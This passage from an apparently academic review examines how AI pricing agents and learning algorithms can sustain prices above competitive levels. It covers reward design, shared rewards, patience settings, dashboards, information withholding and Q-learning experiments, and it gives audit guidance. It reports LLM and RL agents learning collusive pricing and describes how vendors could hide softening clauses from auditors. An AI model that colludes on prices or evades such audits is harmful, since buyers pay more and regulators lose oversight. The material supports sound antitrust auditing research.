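Koçkesen and Ok offer a different reply, for cases where the rival can see that a firm has hired an agent but not what the contract says. In their example, one player offers another either 1 or 5 out of 6. If the second player negotiates in person, they will accept 1, since the alternative is nothing. If they instead pay someone to negotiate, the first player should infer that the negotiator has orders to refuse 1, because otherwise the fee would be wasted. The first player therefore offers 5. This argument applies less well to pricing software,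 because firms buy it mainly to save labour, so a rival that learns of the purchase has no reason to infer anything about the software's objective.

Partial secrecy matters less than complete secrecy. Fershtman and Kalai argue in *Unobserved Delegation* that the benefits of hidden delegation depend on repetition and on the probability that others observe the contract. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* finds that when both sides delegate in games with successive moves, secret contracts can support many outcomes that are better for both players than the usual prediction.

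Kolumbus and Nisan give the most convincing reply for AI agents, which is that a learning rival doesn't need to see an objective because it responds to the prices the objective produces. If both agents start at 40 and firm 1 declares a cost of 14.02, agent 1 charges 42.01 in the first period and its firm earns 1,792, which is 8 less than at the starting prices. Agent 2 then learns that a higher price is more profitable, and from the next period on firm 1 earns about 1,808, which is 8 more than at the starting prices.

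Even if its objective is secret, firm 1 could gain by returning to the true cost once agent 2 has adjusted, earning 1,816 until agent 2 noticed. The reply to Katz's objection therefore works if the rival learns faster than the firm rewrites its objective. This is the case in many online markets, where agents reprice within hours and firms may leave an objective unchanged for months. Katz's objection still holds in a one-off tender, where there are no past prices to learn from.

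### Rewards shared between rivals

No owner acting alone would put a large weight on a rival's profit. If agent 1 weights firm 2's profit equally with firm 1's, while agent 2 counts only firm 2's profit, firm 1 earns 1,736 and firm 2 earns 2,066. If an auditor finds a large weight, a likely explanation is that someone with an interest in both firms influenced the choice.

An agent's reward may reflect the interests of a shareholder who also owns part of a competitor, an arrangement economists call common ownership. An investor who controls firm 1 with 20% of its shares and also owns 10% of firm 2 gains half as much from a unit of firm 2's profit as from a unit of firm 1's. If a similar investor controls firm 2, and both agents pursue what these investors want, the price is 46. It is less clear how common ownership affects a firm's decisions when its shareholders disagree. *A Nash in Nash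 model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition* points out that shareholders with smaller stakes in competitors want the firm to price more aggressively.

Antón and co-authors propose a less direct route in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management* (2021). Owners who hold shares in several competitors gain less from a tough manager, so they tie the manager's pay less closely to the firm's results. The manager then works less hard to reduce costs, and higher costs lead to higher prices. In the two-agent market, a rise in both firms' unit costs from 10 to 11.5 raises the competitive price to 41, even if neither manager puts any weight on the rival's profit. In the data, top managers' pay is less sensitive to performance where common ownership is higher, which supports the paper's central prediction.

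This evidence is about managers' pay and doesn't carry over to software, because a pricing agent doesn't slacken when its reward is weak. An owner who wants the agent to compete less aggressively with a rival doesn't need to weaken its incentives and can instead put a weight on the rival's profit in the agent's reward.

Shared rewards are also an ordinary engineering technique. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. Kolumbus and Nisan cite earlier work in this field showing that altered reward functions can leave every agent with more of what its user really wants. This is welcome when the agents are warehouse robots meant to cooperate, but when they are competing sellers, the losses fall on customers, who have no agent in the training run.

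A software vendor could introduce a shared reward without meaning to. If it trains one model for two competing clients and scores the model on their combined profit, each client's agent has a weight of 1 on the other's profit, and the price rises to 55. Payments between firms can also make an agent value a rival's profit. If two firms each give the other a third of their profit and keep two thirds, each agent values the rival's profit half as much as its own, and the price is 46. Auditors should therefore check for revenue-sharing deals as well as the reward code. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies learning agents that can pay one another. It also cites work showing that some no-regret algorithms allow collusive outcomes and others rule them out, so the risk of collusion also depends on the type of learner.

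*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the general problem as a preference selection game, in which people choose the reward functions of their AI agents and the agents then bargain over a surplus. People have long known that it can help to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. This has practical limits with human negotiators, who bring their own preferences, but an AI agent's preferences are much easier to choose.

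Hadfield and Koh warn that this freedom could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys the surplus. If two owners are dividing 100 and each tells its agent to refuse anything below 60, there is no deal. In price competition, however, the same freedom helps the owners and can harm buyers, because the agents end up competing less aggressively.

It is unclear how easily shared rewards would keep prices high outside these small models. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) also treats collusion between reinforcement-learning agents as depending on the reward function, but finds that when the agents differ, it is hard for all of them to earn more than competitive profits.

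### What happened when people chose the incentives

Fonseca, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *How do antitrust regimes impact on cartel formation and managers' labor market?*, tested in a laboratory whether owners can use pay to encourage collusion. Participants in groups of four played managers selling identical products that cost nothing to make. The cheapest seller served all 24 simulated customers, who would pay up to 10 each, and managers who tied for the lowest price split the customers. After each period there was a 90% chance of another.

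Every manager received a fixed 30 plus a share of the firm's revenue, either 20% or 2%. In most treatments, the four managers could talk before setting prices if all agreed. Some groups faced a 20% chance of an audit in each period, and a group caught with an open chat paid a fine. In one version, the fine was 35% of the managers' revenue share, as if the authorities had fined the firm. In another, it was 35% of their whole pay.

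Managers formed fewer cartels when the fine applied to their whole pay. The larger revenue share didn't lead to more cartels, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and managers who had it generally coordinated worse once they were talking. A likely reason is that a larger share makes undercutting more tempting. At a shared price of 10, each firm takes in 60, but a firm that undercuts slightly takes in almost 240. The extra revenue is worth about 36 to a manager with a 20% share and less than 4 to one with a 2% share.

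Participants later chose a contract for another person's manager, and in the two main treatments 60% chose the larger share. Many said they wanted to motivate the manager to collude. Owners may well try to write objectives that soften competition, but they may be wrong about which ones work, so an auditor who relies on the owner's intentions could flag the wrong clause.

The finding about fines is harder to apply to software. A human manager fears losing pay, but an agent takes a fine into account only if its developer includes the expected cost in the reward. The experiment also involved cartels whose members talked to each other, which differs considerably from two agents that only observe each other's prices.

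### Training language models to be selfish or moral

A language model already has tendencies that can act like an unwritten part of its objective. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to replace these tendencies with known ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by training it further on a small set of example solutions to simple games. One such game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray.

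One version learned from the choices of a purely self-interested player. The other learned from a player who gives equal weight to self-interest and a question associated with Kant: what would happen if everyone did as I do?

The researchers then had pairs of agents set prices in a simulated two-seller market. They used Fish and colleagues' two prompts, the one about long-run profit and the one that mentions undercutting. The figures below are average prices over the last 20 rounds, converted to the markup index.

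| Pair of agents | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two unmodified GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Two self-interested | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Two moral | 0.37 | −0.08 |
| Moral with self-interested | 0.47 and 0.40 | 0.04 and 0.02 |

The unmodified model charged the most with both prompts. It had also cooperated more than its payoffs justified in the simple games, which may partly explain its high prices. A habit of cooperating is pleasant in an assistant, but it raises prices for customers when the other player is a competing seller. In the mixed pair, the moral agent tended to settle on a price and stay there, and under the long-run profit prompt the self-interested agent charged slightly less and earned more.

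The moral agents' low prices are the puzzling part. In the two-agent market, an agent with the moral objective would maximise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p_i-10)(100-2p_i+p_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_i-10)(100-p_i),$$

where the second half is its profit if the rival charges the same price. Two such agents would settle at 46, exactly as if each received a reward for half the rival's profit. Taken literally, this moral objective is a softening clause. It asks what would happen if every *seller* charged this price, and every seller would like a high one.

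Lu and colleagues consider prices below the competitive level consistent with Kantian preferences. That seems right only if the agent also gives weight to its customers' interests, which the training objective did not include. The model may have learned a broader idea of decent behaviour from the examples, or the result may be partly chance, since most pairs played only three runs of 300 rounds with each prompt. The self-interested version didn't match its specification either. Its estimated weight on the Kantian question was 0.17, compared with the 0 assumed in the training examples and 0.05 for the unmodified model.

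Changing the prompt moved the unmodified model's markup index by 0.69, more than the largest effect of fine-tuning under either prompt, which was 0.44. An auditor who compares two models therefore has to give them identical prompts and repeat the comparison with each prompt the firm might use.

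## Settings for patience, retaliation, speed and information

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the prompt about long-run profit raised GPT-4o's prices without changing the payoff from any price. Matching rules and altered rewards change what an agent gains today by undercutting its rival. Other settings keep that gain the same but change the later loss from undercutting, which depends on how soon the rival retaliates and how much weight the agent gives to future profit.

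### How patient an agent has to be

Suppose both agents in the two-agent market charge 55, and each will switch permanently to 40 as soon as the other charges anything else. The threat is credible because both charging 40 is an equilibrium.

Let $\delta$ be the weight an agent puts on next period's profit compared with this period's, so that profit two periods away has weight $\delta^2$, and so on. An agent that stays at 55 earns the collusive profit $\pi_C = 2{,}025$ in every period, which is worth $\pi_C/(1-\delta)$ in total. An agent that undercuts earns the deviation profit $\pi_D = 2{,}278$ once and the competitive profit $\pi_N = 1{,}800$ from then on. Staying is at least as good if

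$$\frac{\pi_C}{1-\delta} \ge \pi_D + \frac{\delta\,\pi_N}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_N} = \frac{253}{478} = 0.53.$$

The fraction on the right is the critical discount factor. Agents need less patience to sustain lower prices. For a price of $40 + x$, the critical discount factor is $9x/(240+x)$, which is 0.22 for a price of 46 and 0.36 for 50. Keppo and colleagues prove that it always rises with the target price under this kind of demand. In their version, an agent that cheats can only drop to the competitive price, which would make the figure for 55 slightly lower, at 0.50.

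A shared reward lowers the figure too. If each agent also earns 20% of its rival's profit, it gets 2,430 at 55. The most profitable undercut is now to 46, which is worth 2,592 to the agent. After a breakdown, the two agents settle at 42.14 instead of 40 and get 2,232 each. The critical discount factor is therefore

$$\frac{2{,}592-2{,}430}{2{,}592-2{,}232} = 0.45.$$

The shared reward makes retaliation milder, since the agents fall back to a higher price, but it reduces the temptation to undercut by more.

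Most firms are far more patient than this. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the threat would hold the price at 55 even if the rival took six years to retaliate. The relevant patience is therefore the agent's, which its developer can set at any level. Even very patient agents might not end up at 55, because charging 40 forever is an equilibrium however patient they are. The critical discount factor shows only whether a high price could last once agents reach it.

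### What each setting changes

The table shows how much weight on the next period's profit is enough to hold the price at 55 when one setting changes and the rest stay as above.

| Setting | Critical discount factor for 55 |
|---|---|
| Rival retaliates in the next period, permanently | 0.53 |
| Each agent also earns 20% of its rival's profit | 0.45 |
| Retaliation ends after two periods | 0.67 |
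| Both agents have a price floor of 44 | 0.68 |
| Rival notices only half of all price cuts | 0.69 |
| Rival takes ten periods to retaliate | 0.94 |

The instruction **"Think long term"** raises $\delta$ or lengthens the horizon. An agent that adds up profit over the current period and the next one undercuts, because 2,278 + 1,800 exceeds 2 × 2,025. If it counts three periods, it stays at 55. "Maximise profit over the next quarter" is more than long enough to keep an agent that reprices daily at 55, as long as the quarter always starts today. If the quarter ends on a fixed date and nothing counts after it, each agent gains by undercutting on the last day. A rival that foresees this gains by undercutting the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. An auditor should check whether the quarter in the code rolls forward or ends on a fixed date.

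**"Avoid price wars."** An agent could read this as an order not to start a price war or as an order not to fight one. If neither agent ever undercuts first, the price stays at 55 without any threat of retaliation. If agent 2 stays at 55 and never retaliates, a profit-maximising rival charges 43.75 permanently and earns 2,278, while agent 2's firm earns 1,519. Buyers pay more than the competitive price under either reading, but the second is expensive for the firm that wrote the instruction.

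**Memory.** An agent can retaliate permanently while remembering only one period. Under the rule "charge 55 if both of us charged 55 last period, otherwise charge 40", a single price cut keeps the price at 40 in every later period, because the two agents never again both charge 55. Shortening an agent's memory is therefore a weak safeguard. The length of the retaliation matters more. If both agents return to 55 after one period of retaliation, they can't sustain that price however patient they are, because an agent that undercuts gains 253 and then loses only 225.

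If the rival takes $k$ periods to respond, the condition becomes $\delta^k \ge 0.53$. If the rival checks prices every ten minutes instead of once a day, the time during which a price cut is profitable can be up to 144 times shorter.

**Price floors.** A floor of 44 raises the lowest price buyers can get, but it limits how far the agents can cut prices in retaliation, so a price of 55 becomes harder to sustain. Whether the floor raises prices overall depends on the price the agents would have settled on without it.

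**Data about rivals.** Let $\rho$ be the chance that the rival notices a price cut. Keppo and colleagues' formula for this case, with the cheating agent free to choose its best response, is

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{(\pi_D-\pi_C)+\rho\,(\pi_C-\pi_N)}.$$

An agent's incentive to undercut depends on what its *rival* can see, so a firm that buys better data for its own agent gives the other firm a reason to keep its price up.

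### Unequal patience and unequal data

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions on pairs of language-model agents. They prompted patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted ones to use 0. In the data experiment, both agents were patient, but one saw only its own prices, sales and profits. The researchers ran each DeepSeek-R1 pairing ten times and repeated the main ones five times with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The table gives prices relative to the competitive level.

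| Pair of agents | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, one without its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both patient, of different model sizes | +21% | not tested |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |

Unequal patience cut the price increase by more than half, and unequal data cut it by about two thirds. In one run with unequal data, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices kept its own at 1.60. The better-informed agent first tried charging more, got no response, and then settled at 1.55 to take some of its rival's customers. This fits the formula, since an agent faces little risk of retaliation from a rival that can't see its prices.

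A difference in model size barely changed the final price, though the agents took more than twice as many rounds to reach it. The formula doesn't depend on how capable an agent is, as long as the agent can notice a price cut and respond.

Other results fit the theory less well. Retaliation can keep prices above the competitive level only if both agents are patient, so a pair with one short-sighted agent should have ended at that level, but it ended 10% above. The GPT-5-mini results departed further from the theory. Three of the pairs charged more than the joint-profit price, which is what a single owner of both firms would charge and is about 31% above the competitive price in this market. The short-sighted pair charged barely more than cost, although each agent could have earned more in the same period by raising its price. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated the discount factor as a general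 hint to price high or low rather than as a number to calculate with.

The paper's title calls collusion between AI agents fragile. That describes the DeepSeek-R1 results well, but with GPT-5-mini, unequal patience and unequal data still left buyers paying more than a monopolist would charge.

### A dashboard for building pricing rules

Many small online sellers use simpler software than this. They fill in a dashboard that tells a repricing tool what to do when they have the lowest price and what to do when they don't. The company that makes the tool writes the dashboard's advice and defaults. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, tested how much such features affect prices.

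The experiment's final data came from 966 participants, recruited online and matched in 483 pairs. The two sellers in each pair offered identical products that cost nothing to make. In each of 50 periods, the cheaper seller sold one unit at its own price, and a coin toss decided ties. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, so the competitive price was 2 and the price that maximized joint profit was 10. Each seller chose a starting price, a rule for changing it after winning the sale, a rule for changing it after losing the sale, and what to do when a rule would take the price outside the limits. These rules then set all later prices, with the two sellers' prices changing in turn. Each pair played five such games, and sellers could rewrite their rules between games.

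The dashboard allowed 67,068 distinct strategies. The researchers calculated the result of every possible pairing and found that any common price from 2 to 10 can be an equilibrium. Sellers can hold a price above 2 with the rule "keep the price after winning, match the rival after losing". A seller who undercuts then wins only until the rival's next turn, and the price never returns to its earlier level.

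All six groups had the same dashboard and could build any strategy. They differed only in the help that came with it:

| Help on the dashboard | Average price | Markup index | Average price against sellers without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 0.18 | 3.23 |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 | 0.19 | 3.18 |
| Price-war warning | 4.13 | 0.27 | 3.56 |
| Warning and a chatbot that favours stable prices | 4.15 | 0.27 | 3.59 |
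| Warning and a menu of three ready-made strategies | 4.26 | 0.28 | 3.53 |
| Warning and one-click tit-for-tat | 5.28 | 0.41 | 3.86 |

The neutral chatbot had no significant effect. All the groups that saw the warning charged significantly more than the group without help, and the one-click tit-for-tat button raised prices the most. It set a starting price of 10 and then matched the other seller's price. In this group, 40% of the strategies were tit-for-tat, compared with 8% in the group without help, so a default can raise prices a good deal even if most people ignore it.

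The menu did not raise prices significantly more than the warning alone. It offered matching, undercutting, and a cycle that undercuts down to the minimum price and then jumps back to the maximum. Sellers split fairly evenly among the three, and the undercutters kept prices down.

The "warning" told sellers that constant undercutting could leave both of them earning less, and that their competitor could see the same text. It also recommended starting near the maximum price, matching after a loss instead of undercutting, raising the price after a win, and jumping back to the maximum when the price fell too low. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole text, and an auditor who finds only "avoid price wars" in a prompt can't assume that phrase would have as large an effect.

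Starting prices seem to explain much of the effect. When Hillenbrand and colleagues accounted for them, the difference between the one-click group and the group without help shrank from 1.85 to 0.23 and was no longer significant. If two agents match each other's prices, the starting price becomes the final price. An instruction such as "Start at 50" may therefore be the most important line in an objective that also contains a matching rule, even though it looks like a technical default.

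For the last column of the table, the researchers matched the strategies from each pair's first game with those of sellers who had received no help. The warning still raised prices by 0.33, and the one-click option by 0.63. These effects are smaller than in the main experiment, which suggests that part of the increase there comes from both sellers seeing the same screen. But a tool can raise prices even if only one competitor uses it.

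The participants weren't professional sellers, and buyers always bought one unit at any price, so high prices never reduced total sales. The comparison between groups is still convincing because the researchers assigned the groups at random and all the groups faced the same market.

The researchers then had language models choose the rules, told them to maximise their own profit and gave them no warning. Llama 3.3, the model behind the chatbot, set lower prices than people without help did, which may be why its advice didn't raise prices. Two newer models, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, also had a reasoning mode, in which they could work through a problem at length before answering. With it on, they mostly chose tit-for-tat with a high starting price, and pairs of GLM-5 agents charged more than any human group. When the researchers mixed all the models and modes, the average price was 3.55, about the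 same as for people without help. Among the 15 mixed pairs in which both models reasoned, it was 5.20, close to the 5.28 that people reached with the one-click option. These models had been given no clause about price wars or patience, so removing such clauses from a capable model's prompt may not be enough to lower its prices.

### Choosing how fast an agent learns

Reacting quickly to a rival's price cut makes retaliation more effective, whereas learning quickly lets an agent move sooner from its current price to a more profitable one. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* studies firms that choose how quickly their agents learn. These agents can't retaliate, and they always end up at the competitive price.

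In the model's example, each agent chooses between a high and a low price. Both firms earn 8 if both prices are high and lose 1 if both are low. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. The low price is better for a firm whatever its rival does. Each agent starts by charging the high price 90% of the time and gradually shifts towards the low one, moving faster when the gain from switching is larger.

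The gain from switching to a low price is 1 against a rival with a high price and 2 against a rival with a low one. When firm 1's agent switches faster, firm 2's agent gains more from switching and also speeds up, so firm 1 has less time to profit from its rival's high price. If firm 2's agent learns at speed 1, firm 1 does best with a speed of about 0.91. When both firms choose their agents' speeds, each settles on about 0.48. This equilibrium speed is proportional to the rate at which firms discount the future, so more patient firms choose slower agents, and buyers wait longer for the competitive price.

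This is the strategic complements case. With strategic substitutes, the gain from switching is larger against a rival with a high price. A faster agent then slows its rival down, and each firm always wants more speed.

Firms prefer slow agents only if, in addition to prices being strategic complements, a low-price firm's loss when its rival also cuts its price is large compared with a firm's gain from matching a low price. In the paper's example, the loss is 5 times the gain. In the two-agent market, with agents choosing between prices of 55 and 40, both are 450, so the ratio is 1. By the paper's equation, the ratio there would have to be above about 3.7 for firms to prefer slow agents, so each firm would instead want an agent slightly faster than its rival's. Auditors should therefore calculate this ratio before they treat a low learning rate as suspicious. Where the ratio is high, they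 need to measure prices over the whole learning period, because a test that records only the final price would show nothing wrong.

### What a shared algorithm discloses

Competitors that use the same pricing service may learn about the market from it. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) examines what information such a service would give its clients if it were designed to maximise their joint profit. In the paper's main model, the firms sell identical products and can't observe current demand, but the service's algorithm can.

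When firms sell identical products, one that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market, and retaliation then drives profit to zero. If demand is constant, the critical discount factor for $n$ firms is therefore $(n-1)/n$, or 0.5 for two firms. When demand varies, undercutting is most tempting while demand is high, because the firm gains unusually high profits now and gives up only ordinary profits later.

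Suppose two such sellers have no costs and face total demand of $s - p$, where $s$ is 60, 100 or 140 with equal probability in each period. They put a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57, on the next period's profit. These are the highest-profit prices they can sustain:

| Demand level $s$ | Monopoly price | Price if the algorithm always reveals demand | Price if it reveals only low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
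| 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 140 | 70 | 23.31 | 60 |

If the sellers know that demand is 140, they have to cut their price to 23.31 to make undercutting unattractive. If they know only that demand is not low, they expect it to be 120 and charge 60, and neither would gain enough from undercutting to do it. Having less information raises their average joint profit from 2,040 to 2,700 per period. When demand is 100, buyers pay more than a monopolist would charge.

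Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this pattern holds generally in their main model. The most profitable policy reveals demand below a cutoff and hides demand above it, and prices are at least as high as under full disclosure at every level of demand. When firms are fewer or more patient, the algorithm can reveal more without triggering price cuts. A more accurate algorithm makes buyers worse off if the uncertainty is about the level of linear demand, but it can make them better off if the uncertainty is about costs.

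A vendor can soften competition by withholding a demand forecast from its clients, and could describe this to a regulator as caution about sharing data. An audit that looks only for leaked information could miss this. The auditor needs to compare the information the system has with what it passes on to each client, and check whether the difference depends on demand.

The model may not fit real vendors such as RealPage, whose clients know a good deal about demand themselves. Sugaya and Wolitzky also point out that a company selling software to one firm at a time may care more about helping its clients out-earn non-clients than about maximising the clients' joint profit. The best policy also changes when products differ, as they do in the two-agent market. If demand is linear and the threatened punishment is a return to the competitive price, the algorithm generally reveals the lowest and highest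 levels of demand and hides a range in the middle.

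## Testing an objective on learning algorithms

When several prices are equilibria, as with the 300-point penalty for undercutting, an auditor can't use algebra to work out which price two learning agents will reach. The auditor can find out by simulating the market and running the paired test in the simulation.

### Running a paired test

The agents need a list of prices to choose from. Whole numbers from 38 to 57 suit the two-agent market, because the list contains both benchmarks and 40 is still the only equilibrium without the clause. The test itself is short:

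```
for version in (with clause, without clause):
    for seed in 1 to 100:
        train two new agents on this version until their strategies stop changing
        switch off learning and random prices
        index[version, seed] = (average price - 40) / 15
        normal = agent 1's profits over the next 100 periods
        go back, and force agent 1 to undercut for one period
        after_cut = agent 1's profits over the same 100 periods
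        gain[version, seed] = discounted(after_cut) - discounted(normal)
report the mean and spread of index for each version, and the difference
report how often gain is above zero
```

Two runs of the same objective can end at quite different prices if they use different seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, so a single run proves very little. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports a large experiment with Q-learning agents in which the markup index had a standard deviation of 0.18 across pairs. With that much spread, 20 runs of each version measure the clause's effect to within about 0.11, and 100 runs to within 0.05. An auditor would need about 110 runs of each version for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.07, the effect a refund promise had on its own firm's price.

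An average can also hide a split between runs. If half the runs end at a price of 40 and half at 52, the average is 46, even though no pair charged 46.

A high index can also mean that the agents have learned nothing. Two agents that pick prices at random from this list charge 47.50 on average, which gives a markup index of 0.5. The auditor should check that the prices have stopped changing and compare them with random pricing as well as with 40.

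The forced price cut shows how the rival responds. Suppose both agents have settled on a price of 50, at which each firm earns 2,000 per period, and the auditor makes agent 1 charge 43 for one period. Agent 1's firm earns 2,112 in that period, a gain of 112. If both agents then charge 44, then 47, and then 50 again, the firm earns 96 less than 2,000 in the first period after the cut and 39 less in the second. If each period's profit gets 0.95 times the weight of the previous period's, the cut costs the firm about 14 overall.

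### The 2020 experiment with Q-learning

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a score for every price in every situation. The situation is usually the pair of prices from the last period, so a list of 20 prices gives 400 situations and 8,000 scores. After each period the agent updates one of them:

$$\text{new score} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{old score} + \alpha\,(\text{reward} + \delta\times\text{best score in the new situation}).$$

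Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the weight on the next period. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$, suppose an agent charges 44 while its rival charges 40. It earns 1,768, and if the old score and the best next score are both 36,000, the score for 44 falls to 35,995. The agent usually charges the price with the highest score, but it sometimes explores by picking a price at random, and it does so less often over time. A reward clause is easy to add or remove because it changes only the reward in this formula.

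Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put pairs of such agents in a market where customers buy from one of two firms or not at all. Firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}.$$

This is logit demand, which economists often use for similar but not identical products. A unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-profit price is 1.93. The agents chose from 15 prices, and the researchers ran each setting 1,000 times. They stopped a run when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which took about 850,000 periods on average with mid-range settings.

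The agents learned to charge well above the competitive price without communicating. The researchers measured this by profit gain, which is 0% when firms earn the competitive profit and 100% when they earn the maximum joint profit. The gain was between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and 85% in the setting studied most closely. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

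Profit gains look larger than markup indices because profit changes little near the joint-profit price. In the two-agent market, a profit gain of 85% corresponds to a price of 49.19 and a markup index of 0.61. The list of prices can also inflate the profit gain, because none of the 15 prices was exactly the competitive one. Two agents charging the next price above it would already have had a profit gain of 12%.

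Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to undercut for one period. The other agent cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the other agent responded with a price of about 1.54. The forced cut lost the firm money in more than 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to punish price cuts, as the theory of retaliation requires.

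Two other results supported this. The profit gain fell to 16% when the weight on the next period was reduced from 0.95 to 0.35, and agents that couldn't remember past prices charged close to the competitive price.

### Do the agents really punish price cuts?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and got an average markup index of 0.67. They also confirmed the response to a forced cut and found that the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then switched off learning and ran other tests on the agents.

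They forced one agent to raise its price to the joint-profit level. In 960 pairs, the other agent responded by cutting its price, much as it did after an undercut. *Beyond Human Intervention* reports the same reaction, averaged over 80 runs. This alone doesn't refute the 2020 reading, because a punishment rule could respond to any change of price. But a seller has little reason to punish a rival for raising its price.

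The next test used a rival that did punish undercutting. It charged a high price until the agent undercut it, then switched permanently to the competitive price. Of the 2,048 trained agents, 77% undercut it within four periods.

The researchers also calculated the most profitable plan against each agent's fixed strategy, allowing for its reactions, and found that it would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. The two-agent market shows how this can happen even when a forced cut loses money. Suppose the rival responds to a price of 43 as in the example above, but stays at 50 when agent 1 charges 46 because it never learned anything about that price. A one-period cut to 43 costs agent 1's firm 14, but a permanent price of 46 earns it an extra 88 per period. The high price lasts only because agent 1 never tries 46 long enough to discover this.

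This contradicts Calvano and colleagues, who found that in about half of their runs neither agent could have done better against the other, and that the agents could be exploited very little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only single departures from a learned strategy. Differences in training may also explain part of the disagreement, though the best plan still gained 10.4% when they trained five pairs with the 2020 stopping rule.

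Re-matching the agents, by pairing ones that had trained in separate runs, lowered the markup index from 0.67 to 0.13, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 42 in the two-agent market. The index fell just as far when the re-matched agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. If each agent had learned a general rule for punishing price cuts, the rule should also have worked against an agent it had not trained with.

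The two papers partly disagree about how to interpret the same result. Calvano and colleagues reported that in 92% of runs, the agents returned to their long-run prices from any starting prices, and took this as a sign of robust cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same in 89% of pairs, but they point out that such a pair will return to its old prices after any disturbance, so a return after a price cut can't show that the agents were punishing the cut.

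Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They found that after a small forced price cut, both agents cut their prices further before returning, and they thought a merely mechanical return would not explain this. But a table of rarely updated scores can send prices almost anywhere on the way back. The newer reading seems more convincing for these agents, although it has been tested mainly in one market with one kind of learner. But *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) still treats the agents' strategies as a punishment scheme and proposes to lower prices by dismantling it.

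Buyers pay the same high price under either reading. Re-matching the agents may also lower prices only temporarily if they keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched agents with learning switched on, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

### How the learning rule changes the price

Agents can reach high prices even if they can't punish rivals. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes simulated two firms with identical products, a unit cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 10. The agents had no memory and their objective was current profit alone, so the competitive price was just above 2.

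Agents that learned only from the price they had charged settled at a median price of 8.39. The other agents could calculate after every period what each alternative price would have earned, and they settled at about 2.13 after roughly 100 periods.

The difference comes from outdated scores. An agent may have last tried a price of 5 when its rival charged 4 and took every customer, so its score for 5 is very low. If both agents later happen to charge 8, a price of 5 would be very profitable, but neither agent tries it again. An agent that calculates the profit from every price would find this immediately.

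More exploration reduced this problem but did not remove it. When Asker and colleagues increased exploration from their lowest setting to their highest, the median price fell from 8.03 to 4.15. Prices fell further when the agents were also programmed with the rule that a higher price never increases sales. All 100 of those runs ended between 2.03 and 3.84.

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists conditions that earlier work had linked to high prices of this kind: little exploration, updating only the price just charged, and agents that often choose the same price at the same time. None of these conditions involves the objective. When Asker and colleagues gave agents a memory and some weight on future profit, all of them charged more than the competitive level, though those that could evaluate every price charged less than the others. So retaliation may explain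 part of a high price and the learning rule another part.

### Deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of scores with a neural network. When the agent learns about one price, it also updates its estimates for similar prices, so it can learn faster. The best-known methods are deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the same scores as Q-learning, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the agent's pricing strategy directly in small steps. Soft actor-critic both estimates scores and adjusts the strategy, and it rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its pricing.

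*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested these methods in the logit market from the 2020 experiment. All results below are for two firms whose agents use the same method.

| Learning method | Experiment | Average profit gain |
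|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | Calvano and colleagues | 85% |
| Q-learning with a table | Deng and colleagues | about 60% |
| DQN | Deng and colleagues | about 10% |
| PPO | Deng and colleagues | about 0% |
| PPO | Frick | over 80% |
| Soft actor-critic | Frick | about 30% |

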